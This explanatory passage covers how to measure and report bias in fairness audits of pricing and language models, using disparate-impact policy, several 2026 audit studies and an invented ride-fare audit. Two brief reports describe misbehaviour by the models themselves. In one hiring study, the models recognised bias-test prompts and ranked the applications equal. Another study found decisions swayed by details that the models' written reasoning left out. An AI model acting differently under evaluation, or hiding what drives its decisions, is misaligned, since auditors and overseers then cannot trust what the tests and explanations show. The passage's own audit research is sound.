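Meanwhile, the federal government has been abandoning disparate impact. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel found the 1978 employment guidelines unconstitutional in its opinion *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. The opinion argues that liability for unequal results alone pushes employers to make decisions based on race, and that the law should reach only practices that suggest intentional discrimination. It also says that anyone challenging a practice must show that the practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would produce a smaller one.

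The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, plans to withdraw its interpretation of the guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gives a target of November 2026 for the final rule, which would take effect in January 2027. According to the article, disparate impact remains in the statute, so workers and state agencies can still bring cases.

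Other agencies have gone further. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reports that the Transportation Department followed in June 2026, and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the Education Department did so in July. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a similar rule that the health department had published by October.

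Changes at two other agencies matter more for consumer prices. The Federal Trade Commission has stopped bringing discrimination cases based on disparate impact, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau faces at least two lawsuits over its removal of disparate impact from its lending rules, and Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* covers the second.

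For now, a company is more likely to have to defend a price gap to a state regulator or a private plaintiff than to a federal agency. Reducing the gap can also create legal risk. Giving customers of one race a discount to bring the gap within a tolerance would itself be disparate treatment. Under the Justice Department's opinion, even a race-neutral change is discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. A company can reduce this risk by removing charges that have no basis in cost, which it would have reason to do anyway.

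### How to justify a band of 5 percentage points

A tolerance set in advance can still be a poor one. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) tested software made by their employer, Anterior. The software helps US health insurers decide whether to cover a treatment, and it either recommends approval or refers the case to a human reviewer. The researchers compared its recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases and set a tolerance of 5 percentage points for differences in error rates between groups.

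Their only justification is that 5 points is the smallest difference considered material in this kind of work, but they don't say who considers it material or why. The software's error rates were about 6% to 7%, so a 5-point tolerance would allow errors in 6% of one group's cases and 11% of another's. A gap of that size means 5,000 additional errors in 100,000 cases.

A tighter tolerance would have changed some of the conclusions. The 95% interval for the difference between women and men ran from −1.7 to 0.7 points, and the interval for age was almost the same, so both results would still pass with a tolerance of 2 points. The interval for income, which the researchers inferred from the type of insurance, ran from −2.6 to 2.8 points, so that result passes with a tolerance of 5 points but would be inconclusive with a tolerance of 2.

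For race, the researchers reported insufficient evidence, even though the unadjusted interval of −4.8 to 3.7 points fell within their limits. Only 920 cases recorded the patient's race, the test had about a 51% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, and the intervals crossed the limit after adjustment. A company that wanted a clean result could easily have reported the unadjusted interval as a pass.

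The audit also treats two kinds of error as equal. Wrongly approving a treatment costs the insurer money, while referring a case unnecessarily can delay a patient's care. Two groups could have the same total error rate even if one had far more delays. Auditors could better justify a tolerance by basing it on the delay, for example by deciding how many additional patients per thousand could reasonably wait for a second review and for how long.

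### Gaps below the tolerance

A tolerance applies to disparities, whatever their cause, and a pass doesn't mean that the prices are lawful and fair. This answers the possible objection that a tolerance lets companies discriminate as long as they don't do it too much. Charging customers even ten cents more because of their race is disparate treatment, and an auditor who finds evidence of it should report it regardless of the average gap.

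The objection is stronger when nobody intended the gap. With a tolerance of 60 cents, a company could let its gap grow from 20 cents to 55 and still pass. At 2 million trips a year, riders in the higher-priced neighbourhoods would then pay $1.1 million extra instead of $400,000. If several companies did the same, those riders would have no cheaper alternative.

Requiring a gap of exactly zero wouldn't solve this, because auditors can't prove that a gap is zero and companies can't keep two averages identical. But an auditor can report the gap in dollars even when the company passes, and set a separate limit on how much the gap may grow from one year to the next. A regulator can also require companies to remove smaller gaps when doing so would cost little, and lower the tolerance as pricing methods improve.

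## Effect sizes in audits of language models

Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can recommend salaries, rate job applicants and suggest prices. An auditor can test one by sending it pairs of prompts (written requests) that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name. The auditor doesn't need a company's records, and doesn't have to adjust for experience or credit risk because they are the same in both prompts.

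In an audit of a language model, the auditor creates the data. The standard deviation in a fare audit describes how much real fares vary, but in a language model audit it depends on which prompts the auditor writes, how often they send each one and what temperature they set. Models usually choose their words partly at random, and temperature controls how random the choice is.

### One salary gap, two values of d

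Suppose a model recommends a salary $500 higher, on average, when the applicant has a man's name rather than a woman's. Across varied jobs, the recommendations might have an SD of $10,000, which gives a d of 500 / 10,000, or 0.05. If the auditor instead sends one prompt about one job 100 times with each name, the answers might have an SD of only $100, which gives a d of 500 / 100, or 5. The gap is $500 in both cases, about 0.6% of an $80,000 salary.

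The d of 0.05 measures the gap against pay differences between jobs. The d of 5 shows that the name almost always changes the answer to that one prompt, but it is not evidence about other jobs. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports a gap of about this size. In its tests, models recommended lower starting salaries to non-white users than to white users with the same qualifications, and the largest average difference was just over $400.

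When d is calculated from repeated prompts, a smaller gap can have a larger d. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, asked 11 models to sort emergency calls into five priority levels. They sent each version of a call 30 times at temperature zero and varied only the caller's opening and closing phrases, so the SD measures how sensitive a model is to those phrases. When a caller reported being followed home, ERNIE 4.5 gave the English version a priority 0.93 levels higher if the victim was a woman, a d of 5.20. In Mandarin, DeepSeek V3.2 had a larger gap of 1.47 levels but a d of only 2.22. DeepSeek's d was lower because its answers varied more, with an SD of 0.66 levels compared with 0.18 for ERNIE (each gap divided by its d).

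If a model always gives one answer to the first version and always gives another to the second, the SD is zero and the auditor can't calculate d. This may be why Guey and colleagues give no d for their largest gap, a difference of two levels.

### Matched answers and the number of repeats

Some audits match the two answers for each résumé and divide the average difference by the SD of those differences. Statisticians call the result d_z, and it isn't interchangeable with the ordinary d. It removes the variation between jobs, but it depends on how many times the auditor asks. Let σ be the SD of answers to one prompt, τ (tau) the SD of the true gap across résumés, and k the number of answers the auditor averages for each version:

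SD of the differences = √(τ² + 2σ² / k)

The table shows what happens to a $500 gap if τ is $500 and σ is $2,000.

| Answers per version | SD of the differences | d_z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,872 | 0.17 |
| 20 | $806 | 0.62 |
| 100 | $574 | 0.87 |

An auditor who applied Cohen's labels to d_z could move the gap from below "small" to "large" just by asking more often.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) wrote male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary for each, once as a regular recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, three of which appear below.

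| Model and role | Gap | Gap as a percentage | d_z |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, regular recruiter | $899 | 1.2% | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek, regular recruiter | $1,924 | 2.3% | 0.37 |
| Llama, senior expert | $2,715 | 2.8% | 0.12 |

Llama's gap was the largest of the ten in dollars but had the smallest d_z. The standard deviation of its differences was about $23,000, compared with about $3,000 for GPT-4o-mini. Keita and colleagues compare models in dollars and percentages because d_z partly reflects how much a model's answers vary between requests.

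The auditor's wording can also affect the gap. The male versions described the applicant with words such as "decisive" and the female versions with words such as "empathetic". In a follow-up with 300 of the résumés and four of the models, the researchers changed the name, title and pronouns separately from these descriptions. In the recruiter role, a male name line alone raised the estimate by $911 to $1,208 for three models. It made no statistically significant difference for GPT-4o-mini, but the male descriptions raised that model's estimate by about 1%. Its gap may have come mainly from the researchers' choice of adjectives.

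### The word-embedding association test

Researchers used effect sizes on language software before chatbots became common. The word-embedding association test, which Caliskan and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares words instead of answers. It uses word embeddings, in which words that people use in similar contexts get similar lists of numbers. The test takes two sets of target words, X and Y, such as men's and women's names, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as words about careers and about family. For each target word w, it calculates

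s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

where cos is the cosine similarity, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. The effect size is

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (SD of s over all words in X and Y)

Because this SD covers both sets of names together, it includes the gap between them, like the whole-population SD described earlier for fares. If all the names within each set have the same association, all of the spread comes from the gap, and with equal-sized sets the SD is half the gap. Then d is 2, and a stronger association cannot raise it.

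Caliskan and colleagues found a d of 1.81 when they tested how strongly names were associated with careers and family, using eight names in each set. Dividing by the pooled SD within the sets would have given a d of more than 4. Cohen's labels are of little use for such values. He had differences between people in mind, but here the cases are words, and researchers pick names that clearly belong to one group. This keeps the spread within each set low, which makes a "large" result easy to get.

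This d also doesn't measure how strong the associations are. If every association were a tenth as strong, the gap and the SD would both be a tenth as large, and d would still be 1.81.

A similar problem arises when researchers give personality questionnaires to language models. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) reports d for six personality traits, based on 400 female and 400 male runs of each model in each language. For one model, Syn-Pro, the gap in emotionality was 0.19 in English and 0.54 in Japanese. The SD here describes differences between runs of one model, rather than differences between people as in a human survey. A model with very consistent answers could therefore have a higher d than humans, even with a smaller gap in questionnaire points.

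### Names in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the format of a question changes the bias an audit finds. An earlier study of charitable aid, by Martin Lukk, found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some minority applicants when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 applications in each field, changed only the names, and sent 40,726 requests to five models. In each request, a model had to rate an application from 1 to 5, give a yes-or-no decision, or rank four applications.

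The researchers planned 36 comparisons across three fields, four demographic groups and three formats. At the 5% level, about two of these would look significant by chance even if names made no difference, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. None of the gaps remained significant.

In hiring, applications with Black names scored an average of 0.047 points higher than those with white names (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092), equivalent to one extra point for every 21 applications. The ratings had an SD of 1.32 points, so d was 0.04. But much of that SD came from the mix of stronger and weaker applications. If the applications had been very similar and the SD had been 0.2 points, the same difference would have given a d of 0.24, which is small by Cohen's conventions. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that, because the lending result was similar, a reader could see a small, consistent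 advantage in these ratings.

The researchers ran equivalence tests to show how large an effect they could rule out. They took their tolerances from gaps Lukk published. In the table, the bound is whichever end of the 90% confidence interval is further from zero, and a result passes if the bound is below the tolerance.

| Hiring result | Tolerance | Bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 0.090 points | 0.084 points | Pass |
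| Ranking, original sample | 0.067 positions | 0.174 positions | Insufficient information |
| Ranking, with 12,000 more ranked applications | 0.067 positions | 0.052 positions | Pass |

The researchers disclose that they collected the extra rankings after seeing that the first sample was inconclusive. They couldn't rule out a ranking gap of 0.067 positions in lending or triage. A pass means that any gap is smaller than the one Lukk found, but it could still be harmful. To judge the harm, an auditor would need to know how many applicants lose an interview because of a difference of 0.05 positions.

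### Effects of the audit itself

The order of the applications mattered about as much as the names. In the rankings, the first applicant listed gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 SDs, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049 SDs, a difference that could be due to chance. Vohra and Ravikiran rotated the order so that each group appeared equally often in each position. An auditor who always listed white applicants first could mistake the effect of order for racial bias.

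A ranking can also fail to produce any measurement. When four applications differed only in the names, only in a hobby or only in the neighbourhood, the models ranked them equal every time. In a separate session, the researchers showed the models these requests and asked what they were for, and the models usually described them as tests of fairness or bias. The ranking results therefore come from sets that mixed applications of different quality, where the purpose was less obvious.

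In one of the study's own checks, the researchers reworded the rating instruction, and applicants with Black names appeared to score 0.42 points lower (d = −0.32). But the schedule had happened to assign Black names to weaker applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the wording changed the racial gap by only 0.01 SDs. An auditor who hadn't made this comparison could have reported a "small" bias against Black applicants that came entirely from how the audit assigned names.

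### Percentages, direction and noise

Percentages avoid the choice of an SD. Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026), in *RupeeBias*, asked nine models for salaries, pay rises, counter-offers and freelance prices in the Indian technology sector. Their 39,150 prompts described people by caste, religion, region, gender, disability or type of settlement. For two answers, a and b, to otherwise identical prompts, the gap is

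gap = |a − b| / ((a + b) / 2) × 100

The average was 20.2%, and it ranged from 8.1% for Gemini 3 Flash to 37.9% for Sarvam 105B.

The vertical bars in the formula remove the sign, so the average doesn't show which group gets less. Suppose a model suggests 1,000,000 rupees for one group and 1,200,000 for another, then reverses the figures when the auditor rewords the question. Both gaps are 18%, so the average gap is also 18%, although neither group gets less overall.

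Nair and colleagues also report Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a model ranks the groups across prompts. DeepSeek V3.2 and Sarvam 105B had two of the three largest average gaps but the lowest consistency in English, at about 0.11. Their rankings under one wording of a question were also almost unrelated to their rankings under another. A signed comparison showed a clearer pattern for disability, with several models suggesting more money for people without a disability than for people with an intellectual disability.

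An average of absolute differences also counts noise as a gap, which can hide a consistent bias. If answers to one prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ, two of them differ by an average of 2σ / √π, or about 1.13σ. With a standard deviation of 10%, the average gap would be 11.3% even if demographic details had no effect on the answers. If the model gave one group 2% less on average, the gap would rise only to 11.4%.

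Nair and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which reduces this noise but may not remove it. An auditor can measure any remaining noise by sending each prompt twice and calculating the same gap between the two runs. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, call the equivalent figure the noise floor. They gave 17 models medical cases that differed only in the patient's race and sex. Changing the patient's identity altered an answer about as often as repeating the same question did, with a median excess of half a percentage point.

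None of Young and Matthews's 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction across the whole study. Every difference in estimated pain was equivalent to zero within one point on a 0-to-10 scale. That margin is half the change that earlier research had found clinically important for patients with chronic pain, which gives it a clearer basis than a margin borrowed from an earlier audit. Young and Matthews still consider it generous, but nearly all the results on one set of 50 cases were also equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point. Their results for opioid prescriptions were less precise and do not rule out larger differences.

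### Small gaps in many decisions

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for details that changed a model's decision but rarely appeared as a justification in its written reasoning. They tested seven models on job, loan and university applications. Most of the biases they detected changed the acceptance rate by 2 to 5 percentage points. When a model accepts about half of applicants, the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome is 0.5, so these gaps correspond to d values of 0.04 to 0.10.

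The researchers argue that a shift of 3 to 5 points still affects tens of thousands of decisions when companies use a model at scale. The arithmetic supports this, since if half of one million applicants are women, a gap of 3 points changes the number of women accepted by 15,000. As with fares, the effects accumulate only if they run in the same direction, and here every gender effect favoured women and every racial effect favoured minority applicants.

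Arcuschin and colleagues describe their estimates as lower bounds because their strict tests discard borderline results. That may be true of the number of biases, but it is doubtful for their sizes, because an effect is more likely to pass a strict test if chance has inflated it than if chance has reduced it. The published gaps may therefore be somewhat too large. Repeating the measurement on new applications would correct this.

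### Testing the labels against raw gaps

For *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) collected 1.9 billion data points by changing the names of politicians, countries and companies in otherwise identical sentences. They report Cohen's d and a p-value for each claim. With so much data, d is more informative than the p-value, but a reader can check one of Cohen's labels only by converting d back into a raw gap.

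But their standardised scores make any label hard to check. For each sentence, the researchers convert the model's answer into a number, subtract the average for all names and divide by the SD across names. A change of 0.01 in a sentence with an SD of 0.01 therefore counts the same as a change of 0.30 in a sentence with an SD of 0.30. Because the numbers are based on the probability of each answer, a "large" d could describe shifts too small to change any answer the model gives. Readers would need the unstandardised scores to tell whether it does.

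The police dispatch audit allows a direct test because its priority levels have a plain meaning. Guey and colleagues say that 30 repeats were enough to detect "moderate" effects, meaning a d of 0.74 or more. With ERNIE's SD of 0.18 levels, a d of 0.74 is a gap of 0.13 levels, equivalent to moving about 4 calls in 30 up by one level. With DeepSeek's SD of 0.66 levels, the same d is a gap of 0.49 levels, or about 15 calls in 30.

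## A complete audit finding, calculated and written up

The invented audit below extends the fare example to show how the same data can produce a reassuring sentence or an accurate one.

### The data and the result

A city wants to know whether a ride-hailing company charges more for trips that start in mostly Black neighbourhoods than for trips that start in mostly white ones. Before anyone looks at the fares, the city decides that a rider's neighbourhood should add no more than $45 a year for someone who takes 150 trips, which is 30 cents a trip, or 2% of a typical $15 fare. This limit applies to the fare gap that remains after adjusting for distance and time of day.

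The auditor draws 40,000 trips per group at random from a year of records. Each group covers about 280 neighbourhoods, with roughly 140 trips from each. Trips from the mostly Black neighbourhoods are 0.3 miles longer on average, and the company charges $1.60 a mile, so distance accounts for 48 cents of the $1.20 raw gap. Adjusting for time of day doesn't change the gap. Allowing for trips that share a neighbourhood triples the standard errors, to about 13 cents for the raw gap and 5 cents for the adjusted one. According to the company's account records, 50,000 people each take about 150 trips a year from the mostly Black neighbourhoods.

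| Figure | Calculation | Result | 95% interval | Cohen's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fare, mostly white neighbourhoods | 40,000 trips | $15.00 | | |
| Average fare, mostly Black neighbourhoods | 40,000 trips | $16.20 | | |
| Raw gap | $16.20 − $15.00 | $1.20 (8%) | $0.95 to $1.45 | |
| d for trips | $1.20 / $6.00 | 0.20 | 0.16 to 0.24 | Small |
| d for neighbourhood averages | $1.20 / $1.50 | 0.80 | 0.63 to 0.97 | Large |
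| Adjusted gap | $1.20 − $0.48 | $0.72 (4.8%) | $0.62 to $0.82 | |
| Adjusted d, SD left after adjustment | $0.72 / $2.40 | 0.30 | 0.26 to 0.34 | Small |
| Adjusted d, SD of actual fares | $0.72 / $6.00 | 0.12 | 0.10 to 0.14 | Below small |
| Tolerance | 2% of $15.00 | $0.30 | | |
| Yearly cost per rider | $0.72 × 150 | $108 | $93 to $123 | |
| Yearly cost to all 50,000 riders | $108 × 50,000 | $5.4 million | $4.7 million to $6.1 million | |

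The company fails because the whole interval for the adjusted gap is above 30 cents. The narrower 90% interval for the equivalence test, 64 to 80 cents, leads to the same conclusion. The raw gap is also well above 30 cents, so the company would fail even if the city had decided not to adjust for distance.

The d values range from below small to large by Cohen's labels, but the labels don't affect the verdict. Measured against the SD of actual fares, the tolerance is a d of 0.05, so a gap would have to reach $1.20, four times the tolerance, to count as small. The lenders' threshold would also have missed the problem, because lenders act on values above 0.30 and the highest d for individual trips is exactly 0.30.

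### Two ways to write it up

An auditor who wanted to reassure the company's customers could write:

> The audit found a statistically significant difference in fares between neighbourhoods (p < 0.001), but the effect was small (d = 0.20). The company's pricing therefore has little practical impact on riders.

Both numbers are correct, and d = 0.20 does earn the label "small". The conclusion about riders doesn't follow from either number. A better version is longer:

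> Trips from mostly Black neighbourhoods cost an average of $1.20 more than trips from mostly white neighbourhoods. Longer trips accounted for 48 cents of this. For trips of the same length at the same time of day, the gap was 72 cents (95% confidence interval 62 to 82 cents), or 4.8% of the $15.00 average fare in mostly white neighbourhoods. The 72-cent gap exceeds the 30-cent limit the city set before the audit. Someone who takes 150 trips a year from a mostly Black neighbourhood pays about $108 more, and the 50,000 people who do so pay about $5.4 million more in total. The audit compared 80,000 trips by pick-up neighbourhood. It did not identify riders' race or establish why fares differ.

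The first version leaves out who pays more. *Reporting Effect Sizes*, a chapter of the same online guide as *Benchmarks*, asks researchers to state what they are comparing with what, and warns against reporting a negative t beside a positive d for the same result. Naming the more expensive neighbourhoods also helps prevent the mistake in the *New Scientist* article on Chicago fares, which reversed the pattern for education.

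The second version gives the gap in dollars. *Reporting Effect Sizes in Original Psychological Research* says an effect size should answer the question that prompted the research, make sense to an average reader and use meaningful units. The city asked what riders pay, and a d of 0.20 doesn't answer that. *Standardized or simple effect size* advises describing an effect relative to something else instead of calling it large or small in absolute terms. Here the auditor could add that 72 cents is what the company charges for an extra 0.45 miles.

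Only the second version separates the raw gap from the adjusted one. A reader who thinks people shouldn't pay more for living further from shops and jobs can use the raw gap of $1.20, which comes to $180 a year. Someone who wants to judge the company's pricing can use the adjusted gap of 72 cents. The first version uses the raw gap without labeling it as raw, so readers can't tell whether longer trips explain all of it.

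The interval replaces the p-value, which shows only that chance is an unlikely explanation. *Reporting Confidence Intervals*, another chapter of the guide, says researchers should give an interval for every effect size they mention. The interval matters most in small samples. Baguley imagines a study of 31 people that finds a correlation of 0.064, which its author dismisses as negligible. The 95% interval runs from −0.30 to 0.41, so the true correlation could be substantial.

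Finally, the second version replaces the word "small" with a comparison between the gap and a limit that the city can defend. *Benchmarks* cites studies that base the smallest effect that matters on people's own reports of what makes a difference to them, on agreement among experts, or on costs and benefits, and it recommends combining these methods where possible. The city's $45 limit would be stronger if officials had asked riders about it first.

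### If the company objects, or passes

Suppose the company responds that drivers are scarce in the mostly Black neighbourhoods, and that adjusting for this reduces the gap to 25 cents. The auditor can publish that figure, but the American Psychological Association's *Journal Article Reporting Standards* (2020) call for a clear distinction between planned and unplanned adjustments, so the auditor should say that the company proposed this one after seeing the result. Adjusting for driver shortages may also hide part of the problem. Even with the adjustment, the company wouldn't pass if the standard error were still 5 cents, because the 90% interval would run from about 17 to 33 cents, which crosses the limit.

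A pass needs equally careful wording. If the adjusted gap were 15 cents with the same standard error, the 90% interval would be about 7 to 23 cents, and the company would pass. The auditor should write that the gap was 15 cents and within the city's limit. It would be false to write "The audit found no disparity"; the findings on Upstart's interest rates were shortened in a similar way. *Benchmarks* notes more generally that only zero means no effect, so a researcher with a tiny estimate can say that it isn't meaningful but not that there is no effect.

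After a failed test, Huang and Hooker recommend checking which factors in the pricing formula might be proxies for race, and repeating the test separately within each risk level and part of the city. In this audit, these tests might show that most of the 72 cents comes from trips near one busy station, or from a surcharge in a few zones. The company could then remove or recalibrate the factor responsible, and the city could set the size of gap that would trigger another audit.

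### What to publish alongside the finding

The full report needs the technical detail, most of which the paragraph for the public can leave out. In its standards, the American Psychological Association asks for the number of cases, the mean and the SD in each group, and the dates of data collection. The standards also cover missing data, the treatment of outliers, and any difference between the intended and actual sample size. For a pricing audit, Huang and Hooker add the time of each quote and the version of the pricing model.

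Publishing the SD is particularly important when trips are clustered. Cochrane, an organisation that produces reviews of medical research, gives a formula in its handbook for recovering a missing SD from a confidence interval. For large samples, it amounts to

SE = width of the 95% interval / 3.92

SD = SE / √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The interval of 62 to 82 cents gives a standard error of about 5 cents. With 40,000 trips in each group, the formula gives an SD of about $7.20, three times the correct $2.40. The formula assumes independent cases, so the interval's allowance for clustering inflates the SD. A reader who used $7.20 would calculate an adjusted d of 0.10 instead of 0.30.

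### When d belongs in the report

The fare audit doesn't need d. A researcher who later wants to combine the result with others can use the means, SDs and numbers of trips. Baguley opposes routinely reporting both raw and standardised effect sizes, because readers tend to assume that standardising makes any comparison valid. An auditor who has to include d should put it after the dollar figures and say which SD was used, as in "d = 0.12, using the $6.00 SD of individual fares".

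The best argument for d is that it can combine outcomes measured on different scales. Suppose several lenders survey customers about how fairly staff treated them, each with its own questionnaire. A regulator can't average the gaps in points, but can average the values of d. Cochrane recommends the SMD for this purpose, and requires reviewers to make all the scales run in the same direction first. The method assumes that SDs differ because the scales differ, not because one lender's customers have more varied opinions. *Patient-reported outcomes in meta-analyses -Part 2* calls SD units misleading when the spread truly differs between studies, and advises against presenting them on their own.

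A simpler common scale is still better if there is one. Cochrane advises converting the units directly whenever a conversion factor exists. For ratings, Baguley mentions using the percentage of the maximum possible score. A gap of 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 5 and a gap of 0.9 points on a scale from 1 to 10 are both 10% of the available range, whatever the SDs.

Standardised units also help with test scores, which have no natural unit. *Benchmarks* cites a reading gap of 0.83 SDs between Black and white American fourth-graders, and one of 0.18 SDs between girls and boys. A programme that raised only the lower-scoring group's results by 0.10 SDs would close about an eighth of the first gap but more than half of the second. Comparing the effect with these gaps is more informative than calling it "below small".

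A lender can also use d to track several outputs, such as predicted default risk, interest rates and credit limits, across versions of a model, but the SD for each output has to stay fixed. Suppose the gap in predicted default risk falls from 2.4 percentage points to 1.8 in a new version, while the SD of the predictions falls from 8 points to 5. If the lender divides each gap by that version's own SD, d rises from 0.30 to 0.36 and the new model looks worse. If it divides both gaps by the old SD of 8, d falls from 0.30 to 0.23.

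Using the old SD for both versions works for default risk because a percentage point means the same thing in each. It can mislead when the units are arbitrary. If a developer halves every credit score and the cut-off, the lender will approve the same people, but a d based on the old SD will fall from 0.30 to 0.15. If d is calculated with each version's own SD, it will correctly stay at 0.30.

### Checking someone else's audit

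Start by comparing the summary with the detailed results, because even careful authors make slips. Huang and Hooker's results list 16 insurers whose risk factor they flagged as a proxy for race, but their discussion gives the number as 17. Then look for answers to these questions:

1. What is the raw gap in dollars or percentage points, and which group is worse off?
2. Does each row of the data stand for a trip, a person or a neighbourhood average?
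3. Which SD did the auditor use to calculate d, and how large is it in the original units?
4. What did the auditor adjust for, did they plan it in advance, and could any of those factors be part of the problem?
5. How wide is the confidence interval, and does it allow for trips that share a neighbourhood or rider?
6. Who set the tolerance, when, and for what reason?
7. How many people pay the extra amount, how often, and is it the same people each time?
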